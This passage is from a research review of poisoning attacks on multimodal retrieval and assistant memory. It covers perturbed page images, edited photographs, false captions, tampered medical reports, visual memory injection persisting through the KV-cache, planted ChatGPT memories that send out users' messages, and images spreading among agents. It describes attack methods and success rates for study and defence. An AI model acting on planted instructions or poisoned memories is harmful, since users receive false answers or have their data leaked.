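The two studies differ in several ways. Zhuang and colleagues allowed visible changes, ran 3,000 steps instead of 250, used a slightly older version of ColPali, and did not require the page to influence a generator. Nobody has separated these factors, so it is unclear how much protection comes from the retriever and how much from the small budget or the second objective. For text retrievers, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that the success of white-box poisoning varied substantially with the retriever, the dataset and the number of injected documents, so a zero success rate for one combination is little evidence about another.

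ColPali does partly resist these attacks. Even with unlimited pixel changes, one page reached its top ten for only about a quarter of unseen questions, and a person can easily spot a page altered that heavily. An attacker would probably do better to target one subject, since five related questions were enough to get a barely altered page into the top five more than half the time on both ColPali and GME.

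### Newer retrievers and page formats

Both studies assume that the attacker knows the retriever. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) suggests that this assumption is easier to meet for an attacker who obtains a copy of the stored vectors. To reconstruct pages from those vectors, the attacker in that study first identifies which of 13 public retrievers produced them. An attacker who can only submit a document would have to guess the retriever, and the perturbed pages that Shereen and colleagues prepared on other models did not work.

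An attacker can also write a visible instruction on the page instead of perturbing it. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested six models and found that they followed injected instructions to add something to the answer or change its format less often when documents arrived as page images than as text. One of the six, Qwen, remained susceptible to instructions that replace the answer, which is the effect a poisoner usually wants. For some models, a small search over candidate instructions closed much of the gap. The models could copy out commands that they did not carry out, so poor legibility does not explain the protection.

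Changes in how systems pass pages to the generator may matter more for perturbations. *Loud and Clear* (2026) found that five earlier methods gave the generator too little visual detail and that more detail improved its answers. The region-level system mentioned earlier can pass on selected parts of a page instead of the whole. A perturbation computed for a full page at one resolution might not work after either change, but a selected region might also carry the attacker's strongest patches without the rest. Shereen and colleagues did not test this, and they leave even ordinary JPEG compression to future work.

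Retrievers have changed too. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* mainly targets Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, which works like ColPali but stores 320 numbers per patch instead of 128. Shereen and colleagues expect their attacks to work on larger models because models with 256 million to 4 billion parameters were about equally vulnerable. That is a reasonable guess for generators, which usually gave the fixed refusal when they received a universal page, but a weaker one for retrievers, because the universal attack succeeded almost completely on CLIP-L and failed on ColPali and GME.

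## False pictures and false captions that need no hidden perturbation

The attackers of page-screenshot stores needed the victim's models, or close copies, to compute pixel changes. A simpler payload is misinformation in a false picture or caption, with no pixel noise and no instruction to the model. The generator reads the item correctly and repeats its content, as operators build retrieval systems to do. Image Z in the pump example, with its valve recoloured blue, is one such payload, and the made-up picture and caption in the black-box attack of Ha and colleagues are another.

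### Changing one detail of a real photograph

An attacker could have an image generator create the false picture from scratch, but the result may lack the features that make the subject recognisable. Liang and colleagues give the example of the blue-chinned sapphire, a hummingbird that a generator may render as a generic blue bird. Their attack, Vis-Poison, starts from a real photograph that answers the question and alters only the detail that determines the answer. For example, it replaces the book in the painter's hands with a sword in Rembrandt's self-portrait as Saint Paul. A vision-language model plans the edit, an image editor makes it, and the vision-language model then checks that the result supports the wrong answer. The attack ran on open models and a single consumer graphics card. One attempt at each of 6,046 questions from WebQA produced 4,416 usable images, or 73%.

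The edited photograph meets the retrieval condition because it is still mostly the original. In a sample of 180 pairs, the cosine distance between the vectors of the original and edited images was less than 0.2 in 98.9% of cases. For the captions, it was less than 0.2 in 88.3% of cases. A caption will probably read "a rooster in a yard" whether the rooster has four toes or five, so the edit matters only when somebody asks about the toes.

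Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 of these images, split evenly among nine kinds of edit, in stores of up to 30,000 everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr30k. The caption-based pipeline used nine captioning models and one text embedding model, and the shared-embedding pipeline used three embedding models. Six generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote answers from the top-ranked image alone. The ranges below cover all these models with stores of 30,000 photographs.

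| Pipeline | Store | Poisoned image ranked first | Attacker's answer, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption-based | COCO | 57.2% to 79.8% | 40.2% to 58.9% |
| Caption-based | Flickr30k | 67.0% to 88.0% | 47.1% to 65.4% |
| Shared-embedding | COCO | 66.8% to 84.1% | 45.6% to 61.2% |
| Shared-embedding | Flickr30k | 70.9% to 87.7% | 48.1% to 63.9% |

These are high rates for an attacker who plants one image per question and knows nothing about the victim's models. But retrieval seems to have been easier in these tests than it would often be in practice. Liang and colleagues describe adding each poisoned image to a collection of unrelated photographs, apparently without the genuine picture of the same subject. If the collection also held the original, the two images would be nearly identical and either could rank first. The same omission weakens their test of passing three images to the generator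 instead of one. The attack's success at the generation stage fell only from 70.6% to 63.1%, but if the other two images showed something else, nothing in the context contradicted the false one.

The poisoned image also ranked first less often in larger stores. With captions from GPT-5.4 on COCO, it ranked first for 89.1% of questions in a store of 1,000 images, 77.9% at 10,000 and 72.0% at 30,000.

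The success rates also count only edits that passed the check. When Liang and colleagues skipped the check and showed GPT-5.4 all 180 candidates from a sample, it gave the attacker's answer for 60.0%, compared with 73.9% for the 134 that had passed. Leaving out the failures is reasonable because a real attacker can discard a bad edit before planting it, but after one try the attacker has no usable image for about a quarter of questions.

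Some false details work much better than others. Once the generator received the image, changes of colour produced the attacker's answer 86.9% of the time and replaced objects 83.0%, compared with 58.0% for changes of count and 53.9% for changes of position. Liang and colleagues suggest that the generators are worse at counting and spatial reasoning. If so, false counts will work better against models that are better at counting.

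### Overriding what the model already knew

A generator that doesn't know the answer has little choice but to trust the picture. To separate these cases from the more worrying ones, Liang and colleagues first put each question to the generator with no image at all. They then computed a poison override rate:

POR = P(attacker's answer with the poisoned image | correct answer with no image)

The attack success rate averaged 62.4% over the six generators, from 59.6% for Llama 4 Maverick to 65.1% for Kimi-K2.6. The reported figures imply that on questions the generators got wrong without help, the poisoned image produced the attacker's answer about 77% of the time. Knowing the answer therefore lowered the success rate by only about 15 percentage points.

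Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain much of the override rate, although a correct answer without an image may be a guess, particularly when the question is whether a bird's tail is longer or shorter than its body. The rate was still 60.6% on the questions that two other models had also answered correctly. A larger qualification is that the prompt presented the image as retrieved context and told the generator to base its answer on it. The rate might be lower under a prompt that invited doubt.

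Models also follow false pictures outside retrieval systems. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tested models on images of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and found that they tended to follow the picture rather than their own knowledge.

In the Vis-Poison tests, average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 83.6% when the genuine photograph replaced the edited one. Training a generator to be more sceptical of retrieved pictures and prefer its own knowledge would lose some of that gain, which is the reason for having a picture store.

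### True pictures under false captions

MM-MEPA, the attack from *Hidden in the Metadata*, takes the opposite approach to Vis-Poison, putting false captions under unaltered pictures. The threat is realistic wherever a site controls its pictures but lets many people edit the descriptions, as some shops and news archives do.

The attack assumes a search that scores each entry by a weighted mix of two similarities, one between question and picture and one between question and caption. Since the picture is fixed, the attacker can raise the score only through the caption t:

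maximise e_q · f(t), subject to e_img · f(t) ≥ τ

Here e_q is the question's vector, e_img is the picture's vector and f turns text into a vector. The constraint keeps the caption similar enough to its picture to pass a check that the two match, and τ is the minimum similarity. No simple method finds the best caption directly, so the attacker has a language model write many false captions, discards those whose similarity to the picture is below τ and keeps the one closest to the question.

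The headline ASR of 91.6% comes from an unusual case. SigLIP, the retriever in that test, found the genuine picture for only 15.2% of questions before any attack, so the false caption had almost no competition. The other retrievers on the same question set, MMQA, and the results on the second set, WebQA, give a fairer idea. In the table, "retrieved" means that the false caption was among the results passed on, one per question for MMQA and two for WebQA.

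| Questions | Retriever | False caption retrieved | ASR, BLIP-2 | ASR, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA | CLIP | 40.4% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| MMQA | OpenCLIP | 43.5% | 53.0% | 40.1% |
| MMQA | SigLIP | 86.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| WebQA | CLIP | 89.1% | 64.5% | 52.4% |
| WebQA | OpenCLIP | 94.1% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| WebQA | SigLIP | 11.4% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

In several rows the attack succeeds more often than the false caption is retrieved, which can't be the caption's doing. The likely cause is the scoring. An answer counts as a success if its words appear anywhere in the planted caption, so a short answer can match by accident. The SigLIP row for WebQA suggests that such accidents are common. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain away. With CLIP on WebQA, exact-match accuracy dropped from 36.0% to 5.8% with BLIP-2 and from 38.3% to 7.9% with LLaVA. (Rephrasing the questions barely weakened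 the attack.)

### Which of the two a generator follows

These two attacks give only limited evidence about whether generators follow the picture or the caption when the two disagree. Vis-Poison gave the generator no text, so it did not test such a disagreement. MM-MEPA did, but only with two older generators.

In controlled tests, models differed in whether they followed a photograph or a document that contradicted it. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, gave four open models ordinary photographs with a document that named the wrong object, colour or position. Two LLaVA models tended to follow the document, while InternVL3 and, less strongly, Qwen2-VL tended to follow the photograph. All four were right more than 92% of the time when the document was true. When it was false, they abandoned between 34.8% (InternVL3) and 71.4% (the smaller LLaVA) of those correct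 answers for the document's claim. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested 11 models and found that persuasive false text cut performance by 48.2% on average.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation that accommodates both kinds of model. They measured how strongly each source favours one answer over another when the model receives it alone, then predicted the model's choice when it receives both:

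s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

Here s is the log-odds in favour of the text's answer, e_T and e_V are the strengths of the text and the picture as evidence, and π₀ is the model's leaning before it receives either. The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for a given model and type of material. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the four models tested and 69% in the fourth. Unaltered passages were 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the pictures, because a passage states its answer and a picture has to be interpreted. A model can therefore follow the text even if it gives pictures more weight.

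The same formula roughly describes three poisoning attacks. In the invented example below, positive numbers favour the attacker's answer. Both models initially lean towards the truth (π₀ = −1). A false caption counts for +3, a false picture for +2 and a true picture for −2. Both models have β_V = 1, and β_T is 1.2 for the text-leaning model and 0.6 for the picture-leaning one.

| What the generator receives | Text-leaning model | Picture-leaning model |
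|---|---|---|
| False picture, no text (as in Vis-Poison) | 73% | 73% |
| True picture, false caption (as in MM-MEPA) | 65% | 23% |
| False picture, false caption | 99% | 94% |

Each percentage is the probability of the attacker's answer when the only alternative is the true answer. Only the middle row depends much on the model. This pattern fits the large gap that Ha and colleagues found between a false caption paired with the original picture and one paired with a matching false picture. It also suggests that an attacker who doesn't know which model generates the answers should make the picture and caption agree.

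Which source a model prefers can also depend on the order in which the sources appear. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) gave 13 models two conflicting passages, one typed and one rendered as a picture. Swapping their order reversed the overall preference of eight models on one dataset and six on the other. The LLaVA models favoured the typed passage in either order, so MM-MEPA's results with LLaVA are weak evidence about newer generators. These were pictures of text, and models may treat photographs differently. But *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that placing an image after the conflicting text shifted answers towards the image. The order in which a developer places captions and pictures in the prompt therefore affects which kind of poisoning works better, though the developer probably doesn't know this.

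### Errors a doctor might accept

Unlike Vis-Poison and MM-MEPA, the attack in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* does not need the question in advance. It targets systems that use the patient's own scan to search a store of medical images and reports, then pass the best match to the generator.

The false content is in the reports. The researchers argued that a medically trained model will reject or correct a blatant error, so they had a language model make changes that a clinician could see as a difference of opinion. These changes shift the severity of a finding, replace a diagnosis with a similar-looking one that is about as likely, or alter the urgency of follow-up.

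The images in this attack carry a hidden perturbation of up to 16/255, so the attack only partly belongs with those above. The perturbation serves only to get the images retrieved. Scans of one body part look alike and form tight clusters, and the attacker moves each image towards the centre of a cluster, as with the topic hubs described earlier. The attacker needs a sample of the store's contents to do this. When the researchers kept the perturbed images but restored the true reports, the systems recovered, so the false reports caused the damage.

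They planted 40 entries, under 1% of each store, and tested three retrievers (CLIP, BGE-VL and SigLIP) and five generators. The tasks were answering yes/no and multiple-choice questions, writing chest X-ray reports, and classifying tissue samples. The table gives GPT-5's results on one dataset for each task. Except for the report scores, 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means perfect.

| Task | No retrieval | Clean store | Poisoned, CLIP | Poisoned, BGE-VL | Poisoned entry retrieved |
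|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (IU-XRay) | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 87.4 |
| Multiple choice (MIMIC-CXR) | 74.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 | 72.3 | 44.4 |
| Reports, factual consistency (IU-XRay) | 61.1 | 84.9 | 76.9 | 84.2 | 69.4 |
| Tissue classification (MHIST) | 31.4 | 69.2 | 48.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |

Averaged over all the tests, the attack reduced performance by 8.78%. This is much lower than Vis-Poison's rates, but the two aren't directly comparable because the attacker here chooses neither the question nor the answer. The average also includes many patients whose scans never retrieved a poisoned entry. In the test with CLIP on IU-XRay, a poisoned entry ranked first for 32.6% of queries and reached the top five for 75.9%. The last column covers only queries that retrieved a poisoned entry. On the multiple-choice questions in that group, GPT-5 did far worse than with no retrieval. Part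 of that drop could be due to harder cases, since the study has no clean score for the same subset.

Subtle errors plausibly do more damage than obvious ones, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of subtlety. The comparison attack, which did less damage in most tests, used optimised strings of words rather than obvious medical mistakes, so the results don't show how much less damage such mistakes would have done.

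In the same study, two doctoral students in medicine had trouble picking the false reports out of 200 texts. When 20 of the texts were false, their average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.49 out of 1. When two were false, it was 0.09. The students did better than if they had flagged every text, which would have scored 0.18 and 0.02, but they were not reliable enough to screen a collection.

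### Planted lies and honest mistakes

Most collections contain wrong images that nobody planted. A photograph may show pump 4 before someone repainted its valve, or show pump 5 under the wrong label. Suppose a technician uploaded a photograph of pump 4's blue valve years ago, when it was accurate, and an attacker uploads the identical file today to mislead people. Any test that examines only the file must give the same result both times, so no such test can detect intent or tell that a photograph has become false because the equipment has changed.

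A file test can at most find signs of editing, which don't show whether a picture is false. Many edited pictures are honest, such as a product photograph with a cleaned-up background, and many false ones are unedited. Every picture in an MM-MEPA attack is genuine. Comparing a picture with its caption doesn't reliably identify false captions either, because *Hidden in the Metadata* found that they were about as similar to their pictures as true captions were.

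Even the narrower task of detecting edits is hard when the edits are small. Liang and colleagues ran the forgery detector TruFor on 180 of their poisoned images, and it caught 3.89%. A check of the captions for malicious instructions and false claims caught 22.78%. Detection is difficult because a local edit can change what a photograph means while leaving most of its pixels intact (*WildAIGC-Bench*, 2026).

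Larger tests gave similar results. In *DailyBench* (2026), 15 of 17 detectors scored between 45% and 55% on images locally edited with FLUX-Fill, where guessing scores 50%. Four detectors scored between 49.7% and 50.7% on edits by FLUX.2-klein, the editor family that Liang and colleagues used. *TGIF2* (2026) also found that editors that redraw the whole picture weaken or destroy the traces that forensic tools look for.

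Some detectors do better on larger changes, but they may be detecting the image processing rather than the change itself. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) found that the B-Free detector separated pictures with replaced backgrounds from authentic ones almost perfectly. The paper also compared pictures in which one object had been added or removed with unedited pictures that had only passed through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image. B-Free usually rated the unedited pictures as more likely to be artificial. An operator who relied on it could reject harmless re-encoded files and accept the picture with the false valve.

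The file alone does not show whether an image was planted or is an honest mistake. An attacker chooses a planted image to match a question they expect somebody to ask. It may be a near-copy of a picture already in the store, and it may have arrived with others from the same account. Both kinds of image are equally harmful to a technician who needs to know the colour of a valve, and the operator should remove either. A planted image is also a reason to check everything else from the same source, whereas correcting an outdated photograph ends the problem.

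## What it means for an image's effect to persist

A false photograph in a shared library can mislead people for as long as it stays there. It is less clear how long an image can affect an assistant that receives it in a conversation, partly because researchers use words such as "persistent" and "memory" for at least four different things. Each needs its own test, and every test should be repeated with an unaltered image in the same place, since a model may give a bad answer even when the image has not been altered.

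| Kind of persistence | What carries the effect | Test | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The image, still in the conversation | Show the image, discuss other things, then ask the question the attacker is waiting for | Closing the conversation |
| Cache | Values the model computed while it had access to the image | Hide the image, keep those values, then ask | Recomputing the values without the image |
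| Saved memory | The stored image, or a text derived from it | Start a new session without the original, then ask | Deleting the record and anything copied from it |
| Spread | Copies in other agents' stores | Give the image to one agent, then check agents the attacker never reached | Agents losing copies faster than they pass them on |

Saved memory and the current context can overlap. As Guo and colleagues point out, an image that an agent retrieves from its store belongs to both.

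### An image that stays in the conversation

A chatbot usually keeps an uploaded picture in its context for the whole conversation, so the picture can influence an answer many turns later. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker perturbs an appealing photograph within a budget of 8/255 and posts it online. Someone downloads it, asks a chatbot where it was taken, and gets the right answer. The conversation continues normally until the user asks which stock to buy, when the model recommends the one the attacker chose.

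The attacker looks for a perturbed picture x′ that does two things at once:

maximise log p(y_a | t_a, x′) + log p(y* | c_k, t*, x′)

Here t_a is the user's first question and y_a is a normal answer to it, while t* is the trigger question and y* is the attacker's answer. The conversation before the trigger is c_k. The first term keeps the opening reply normal. Without it, the attacker's message leaked into unrelated replies. The attacker doesn't know how long the user will chat before asking about stocks, so the optimisation lengthens c_k every five steps, up to eight turns, and then starts again with the shortest version. Without these additions, the attack failed almost completely after the first turn.

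Schlarmann and Hein tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four targets: a stock, a political party, a phone and a car that doesn't exist. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the attacker's answer to the trigger question and had not mentioned it earlier. The attack worked on at least some pictures for every model and target. It also worked in conversations of up to 27 turns and more than 10,000 tokens, including some made up entirely of unseen questions about planning a holiday. It did not work on every picture, but an attacker can test many and publish only the ones that work.

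The attacker needs full access to the model or to the public model it was built from, and each test conversation contained only one picture. Despite its name, the attack writes nothing to saved memory, so its effect ends with the conversation.

### Influence left in the cache

Long-running agents often drop old images to save space. Whether removing a poisoned image partway through a conversation ends its effect depends on what else the system keeps.

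As a model processes a conversation, it computes vectors called keys and values for each token (a piece of a word or of an image). The model uses these vectors when it processes later tokens, so a word on turn 10 can depend on a picture from turn 1. Recomputing them for every reply would be slow, so the system stores them in a key-value cache. If the model writes "This is pump 4" after receiving a picture, the cached vectors for those words reflect the picture, and deleting the picture's own entries doesn't change them.

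Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, tested whether an attack can survive this way. They say an attack persists if the altered image still changes the answer to the trigger question after the model has lost access to that image, compared with the unaltered image in the same position. The original attack's success rate fell to 0% when they masked the image just before the trigger question, so that no later token could attend to it.

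They then changed the second term of the objective so that the optimisation computes the attacker's answer with the image already masked:

log p(y* | c, t*, x′ masked, cache computed while x′ was visible)

The image can now improve this term only by changing the vectors of later tokens. The effects of the resulting images did persist on Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models Schlarmann and Hein had attacked.

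| What the system removes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original attack image, masked at the trigger | 0% |
| New image, masked at the trigger or after the first turn (stock and party) | About 80% to 90% |
| The same (car and phone) | About 40% to 60% |
| Everything before a summary the model has written, but not the summary's cache (stock and party) | 89% |
| The same, with the image masked after the first turn | 70% |

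Dobre and colleagues also extended the conversations to 100 turns, or up to about 40,000 tokens. Images optimised on conversations of up to 12 turns still produced the stock recommendation in 85% of cases. That figure counts only the best of three attempts per image, chosen by its success in the test conversations, which a real attacker could not know in advance. The average over all attempts was 42%. The two summary figures also use the best of three attempts.

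A further experiment confirmed that the cache carried the effect. Dobre and colleagues kept the text of each conversation word for word but rebuilt the cache with the unaltered picture, and the attack never succeeded. When they built the cache with the altered picture and the text of a conversation the model had held with the unaltered one, the attacker's answer returned in 57% to 92% of the cases where the full attack had worked, depending on the version of the attack.

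An operator can therefore end this kind of persistence by recomputing the cache from the remaining text, though this is slower and sometimes reduces accuracy. The study didn't test systems that pass only the summary's text to a new session, but the effect should end there too, because an attack counted as successful only if the summary didn't mention the target. The attack needs full access to the model, and the study didn't try it on models the attacker can't inspect.

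### Records that an assistant saves

Saved memory can outlast both the conversation and the cache. The test for persistence is to start a new session in which only that memory could carry over the image's effect.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated this on ChatGPT in 2024. In *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he tried to get instructions to the assistant through a Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. The document worked well. ChatGPT saved each of its bullet points as a memory and used them in a new conversation. The uploaded image also caused ChatGPT to save memories, though it saved them as text. The web page worked only some of the time. Rehberger could also plant dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

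His second demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, used only text on a web page to plant a memory. The memory instructed ChatGPT to send the user's messages and its own replies to an attacker's server, in that conversation and all later ones. The attack used images only to send out the data, as in the Zenity Labs demonstration. In September 2024, OpenAI blocked this way of sending out data in the macOS app, but a website or document could still write memories.

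The promotional campaigns that Microsoft reported in February 2026 also used only text. Companies put links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, and the prompt asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts like this in links sent by email. All came from real businesses, some in health and finance, and free tools made the links easy to produce. The researchers counted attempts, however, and Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports about its own Copilot.

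The most detailed measurements come from *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), another text-only study. Its attack hides instructions in documents that a user gives to an assistant, such as news articles and code, so that the assistant saves a false fact about the user. The paper calls this sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory stays dormant until a later conversation touches on it. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must store the memory, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it. The first two steps resemble getting an image into a knowledge base and meeting the retrieval condition.

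The table shows three of the six models tested. In the last two columns, the later question is related to the false memory.

| Model | False memory concerns | Stored | Retrieved later | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Preferences or beliefs | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| | Actions by an agent | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Preferences or beliefs | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
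| | Actions by an agent | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preferences or beliefs | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| | Actions by an agent | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |

Claude was the hardest to poison, but mainly at the first stage. Once a false memory about an agent's actions was stored and retrieved, Claude still acted on it 60% of the time. The storage figures are for assistants that decide what to save themselves. The rates were lower for all three models when a separate program decided.

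When a separate program managed the memory, the whole chain succeeded for 41.0% to 73.9% of related questions about preferences or beliefs, depending on the model, and for 3.0% to 66.0% of related questions about actions. It succeeded for at most 5% of unrelated questions. The false memory rarely affects responses until the user raises its subject, which makes it hard to notice.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried the attack on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. These figures probably overstate the risk, since the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their own tests, and they measure only whether the memory was saved. The researchers did not report a live test on Gemini.

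The evidence on saved memory in commercial assistants is therefore mostly about text. In research systems, however, Bouzidi and colleagues corrupted an agent's memory using only imperceptibly altered images.

### Images that pass from agent to agent

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated a population of agents that chat in random pairs. Each agent keeps an album of up to ten recent images. In every round, half the agents ask questions and half answer. A questioner plans what to discuss, uses CLIP to retrieve the image in its album that best matches the plan, and sends it to its partner with a question. The partner answers and saves the image in its own album. Gu and colleagues optimised one image to be, in effect, a hub image, which any questioner holding it would retrieve whatever the plan. They also optimised it to make both agents then produce a harmful text chosen in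 advance.

They modelled the spread like an epidemic. If c is the share of agents carrying the image, then

dc/dt = β c (1 − c) / 2 − γ c

where β is the chance that a carrier passes the image to its partner when it asks a question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The image dies out if β is at most 2γ, and otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

Album length largely determines γ. An album is a queue that drops its oldest image when a new one arrives. An agent receives an image when it answers, which happens in about half the rounds. Clean images would therefore push out a poisoned one after about 4 rounds in a two-image album and about 20 rounds in a ten-image album, making γ roughly 0.25 and 0.05 respectively. If carriers always pass the image on, the formula gives a final share of 50% for the short album and 90% for the long one.

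The simulations with 256 agents and a budget of 8/255 show a similar difference, although not such a low ceiling.

| Images per album | Agents producing the harmful text in round 16 | First round in which 90% did so |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.1% | 23.8 |
| 6 | 85.7% | 18.0 |
| 10 | 85.5% | 18.0 |

Even the shortest albums eventually reached 90%, probably because carriers keep sending one another fresh copies, so the image becomes harder to lose as it spreads. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats γ as constant. Longer albums help the attacker only up to a point, because the poisoned image has more clean ones to outrank. In a version of the attack that altered only a thin border, the share in round 16 fell from 88.3% to 78.1% when albums grew from six images to ten.

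The study is best known for simulating a million agents, nearly all of which the image reached within 32 rounds. Gu and colleagues attribute this to one image in one agent's memory, but to save computing time they started that run with copies in 1,024 albums. By their formula, a single copy would need about 14 more rounds in the best case, so the shortcut doesn't change the conclusion much. The random pairing and the uniform agents matter more. The agents mostly ran LLaVA-1.5, a model now several generations old. A later study of defences, *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), also relied mainly on LLaVA-1.5, in a simulation of 128 agents, and notes that the attack spreads more easily when every agent has the same model. The simulations show that images can spread this way, but not how fast they would spread among a company's agents, which talk to particular partners about particular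 tasks.

### What persistence adds to an attack

A persistent attack can take effect after the picture or page that carried it is gone. A filter that checks the current conversation for malicious pictures or pages will miss it if the harmful part is now a line in the assistant's memory. In an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says a planted fact may resurface weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with".

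By then the user has little reason for suspicion. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a stranger's document may be wary of the summary, but probably won't think of the document a month later when asking for advice on software. The assistant also has less basis for rejecting a false memory, since it looks like something the user said.

One exposure can also affect many answers. In the sleeper study, GPT-5.5 retrieved a stored false preference for 92% of related questions and followed it in 54% of those cases, or about half of all related questions. At that rate, if the user asks 20 such questions over a year, about ten answers will favour the attacker. An ordinary prompt injection would have to succeed ten separate times to do the same.

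### Whether users can inspect and delete memories

Rehberger and Microsoft both advise users to read what their assistant remembers and delete anything false. This works best when the memory is a list of short sentences. In 2024, ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when it saved something, and the user could click the notice to read the new entry.

That safeguard depends on people noticing entries they didn't make, but they don't ask for most entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of ChatGPT logs, found that the system made 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates without a command from the user. Because unfamiliar entries are normal, a false one that matches the user's interests would be easy to miss.

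The list has also become less complete. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026), ChatGPT began moving in June from a list of stored facts to a summary it builds from many conversations and keeps revising. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that this summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers, and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Some users can switch back to the older list.

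In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026, *FORGETMENOT*) gave five assistants invented personal details in conversation, then compared what the memory page displayed with what the assistant revealed when asked about each detail. On average, the questions uncovered 21 percentage points more of the details than the page did. The difference was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude.

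Deletion also didn't always work. After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything, ChatGPT still revealed the details in 17.8% of tests, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. These were ordinary personal details, not an attacker's lies, but there is no obvious reason a planted fact would be easier to remove. OpenAI tells users that to remove a saved fact they must delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any copies in files or connected apps.

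In experiments on Gemma 3 models, Ramesh (2026, *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*) deleted the rows of memory that belonged to one exchange. A test could still distinguish the result from a memory that had never contained the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already influenced other rows. This is weaker evidence of harm than the leaks Jarin and colleagues found, because a detectable trace need not change any answers.

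The objection still has some force for text, because deleting a false memory will often work, and a user can open a stranger's file in a temporary chat, which OpenAI says doesn't create or update memories. It is much weaker for images. A user can recognise "the user prefers Brand X" as false, but a perturbed photograph in an agent's album looks like any other. Even a user with a complete list could not tell which picture to delete without knowing where each one came from.

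## How memory format decides whether a malicious image keeps working

Whether an agent's memory stores a raw image, a short fact, or something in between determines which parts of an attack can persist beyond the session in which the image arrived.

### One lunch photograph in five formats

Suppose a user with a dairy allergy photographs a plate of pesto pasta topped with Parmesan and sends it to an assistant that keeps a food diary. An attacker wants the diary to record a bowl of fruit. The attacker could add pixel noise that makes vision models read the pasta as fruit, swap in an ordinary photograph of fruit, or add small print telling assistants to record the meal as dairy-free. (The two dishes come from a test case by Bouzidi and colleagues, and the rest is invented.)

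The table shows what each format would keep. The entries are inferences from how the formats work, and real systems often combine several.

| Format | What the store might hold | Pixel noise | Visible false content | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image with embedding | The photograph, its vector and the user's message | Stays, unless the system compresses or resizes the file | Stays | Stays, as words in the picture |
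| Caption | "A bowl of sliced fruit" | Goes, but any false description it caused stays | Stays if the caption mentions it | Stays only if the caption copies it |
| Summary | "The user ate light lunches this week" | Goes, and the false description may go too | Often disappears among other meals | Disappears, or turns into a claim about the user |
| Graph entry | The photograph linked to other meals, or a relation such as "user ate fruit" | Stays only if the entry holds the file | Stays, with links to related records | Stays if the entry holds the file or quotes the words |
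| Short fact | "Tuesday's lunch was dairy-free" | Goes, but any false fact it caused stays | Stays if the model extracts that fact | May become the fact itself |

An attacker can most easily get a malicious image saved when the system keeps the raw file, because no model has to misread the image at that stage. If the system keeps only a caption, the noise in the image has to fool the captioning model only once. After that, the attack no longer depends on the pixels. A better vision model or a forensic check cannot correct the record later, because the system has stored only an ordinary sentence.

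Condensing can remove a single false lunch record from a week of true ones. It can also extend the harm to every meal, if a model rewrites the small print as "the user can eat dairy". Much depends on how well the attacker can control the wording. *MemPoison* (2026), an attack on text agents, kept a high success rate after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the system consolidated, updated and forgot records. Consolidation did more damage to genuine memories, and normal accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.81 as summaries merged details or added unsupported ones. But that attacker wrote the text to survive condensing, and someone who controls only pixels can't choose a caption's words so precisely.

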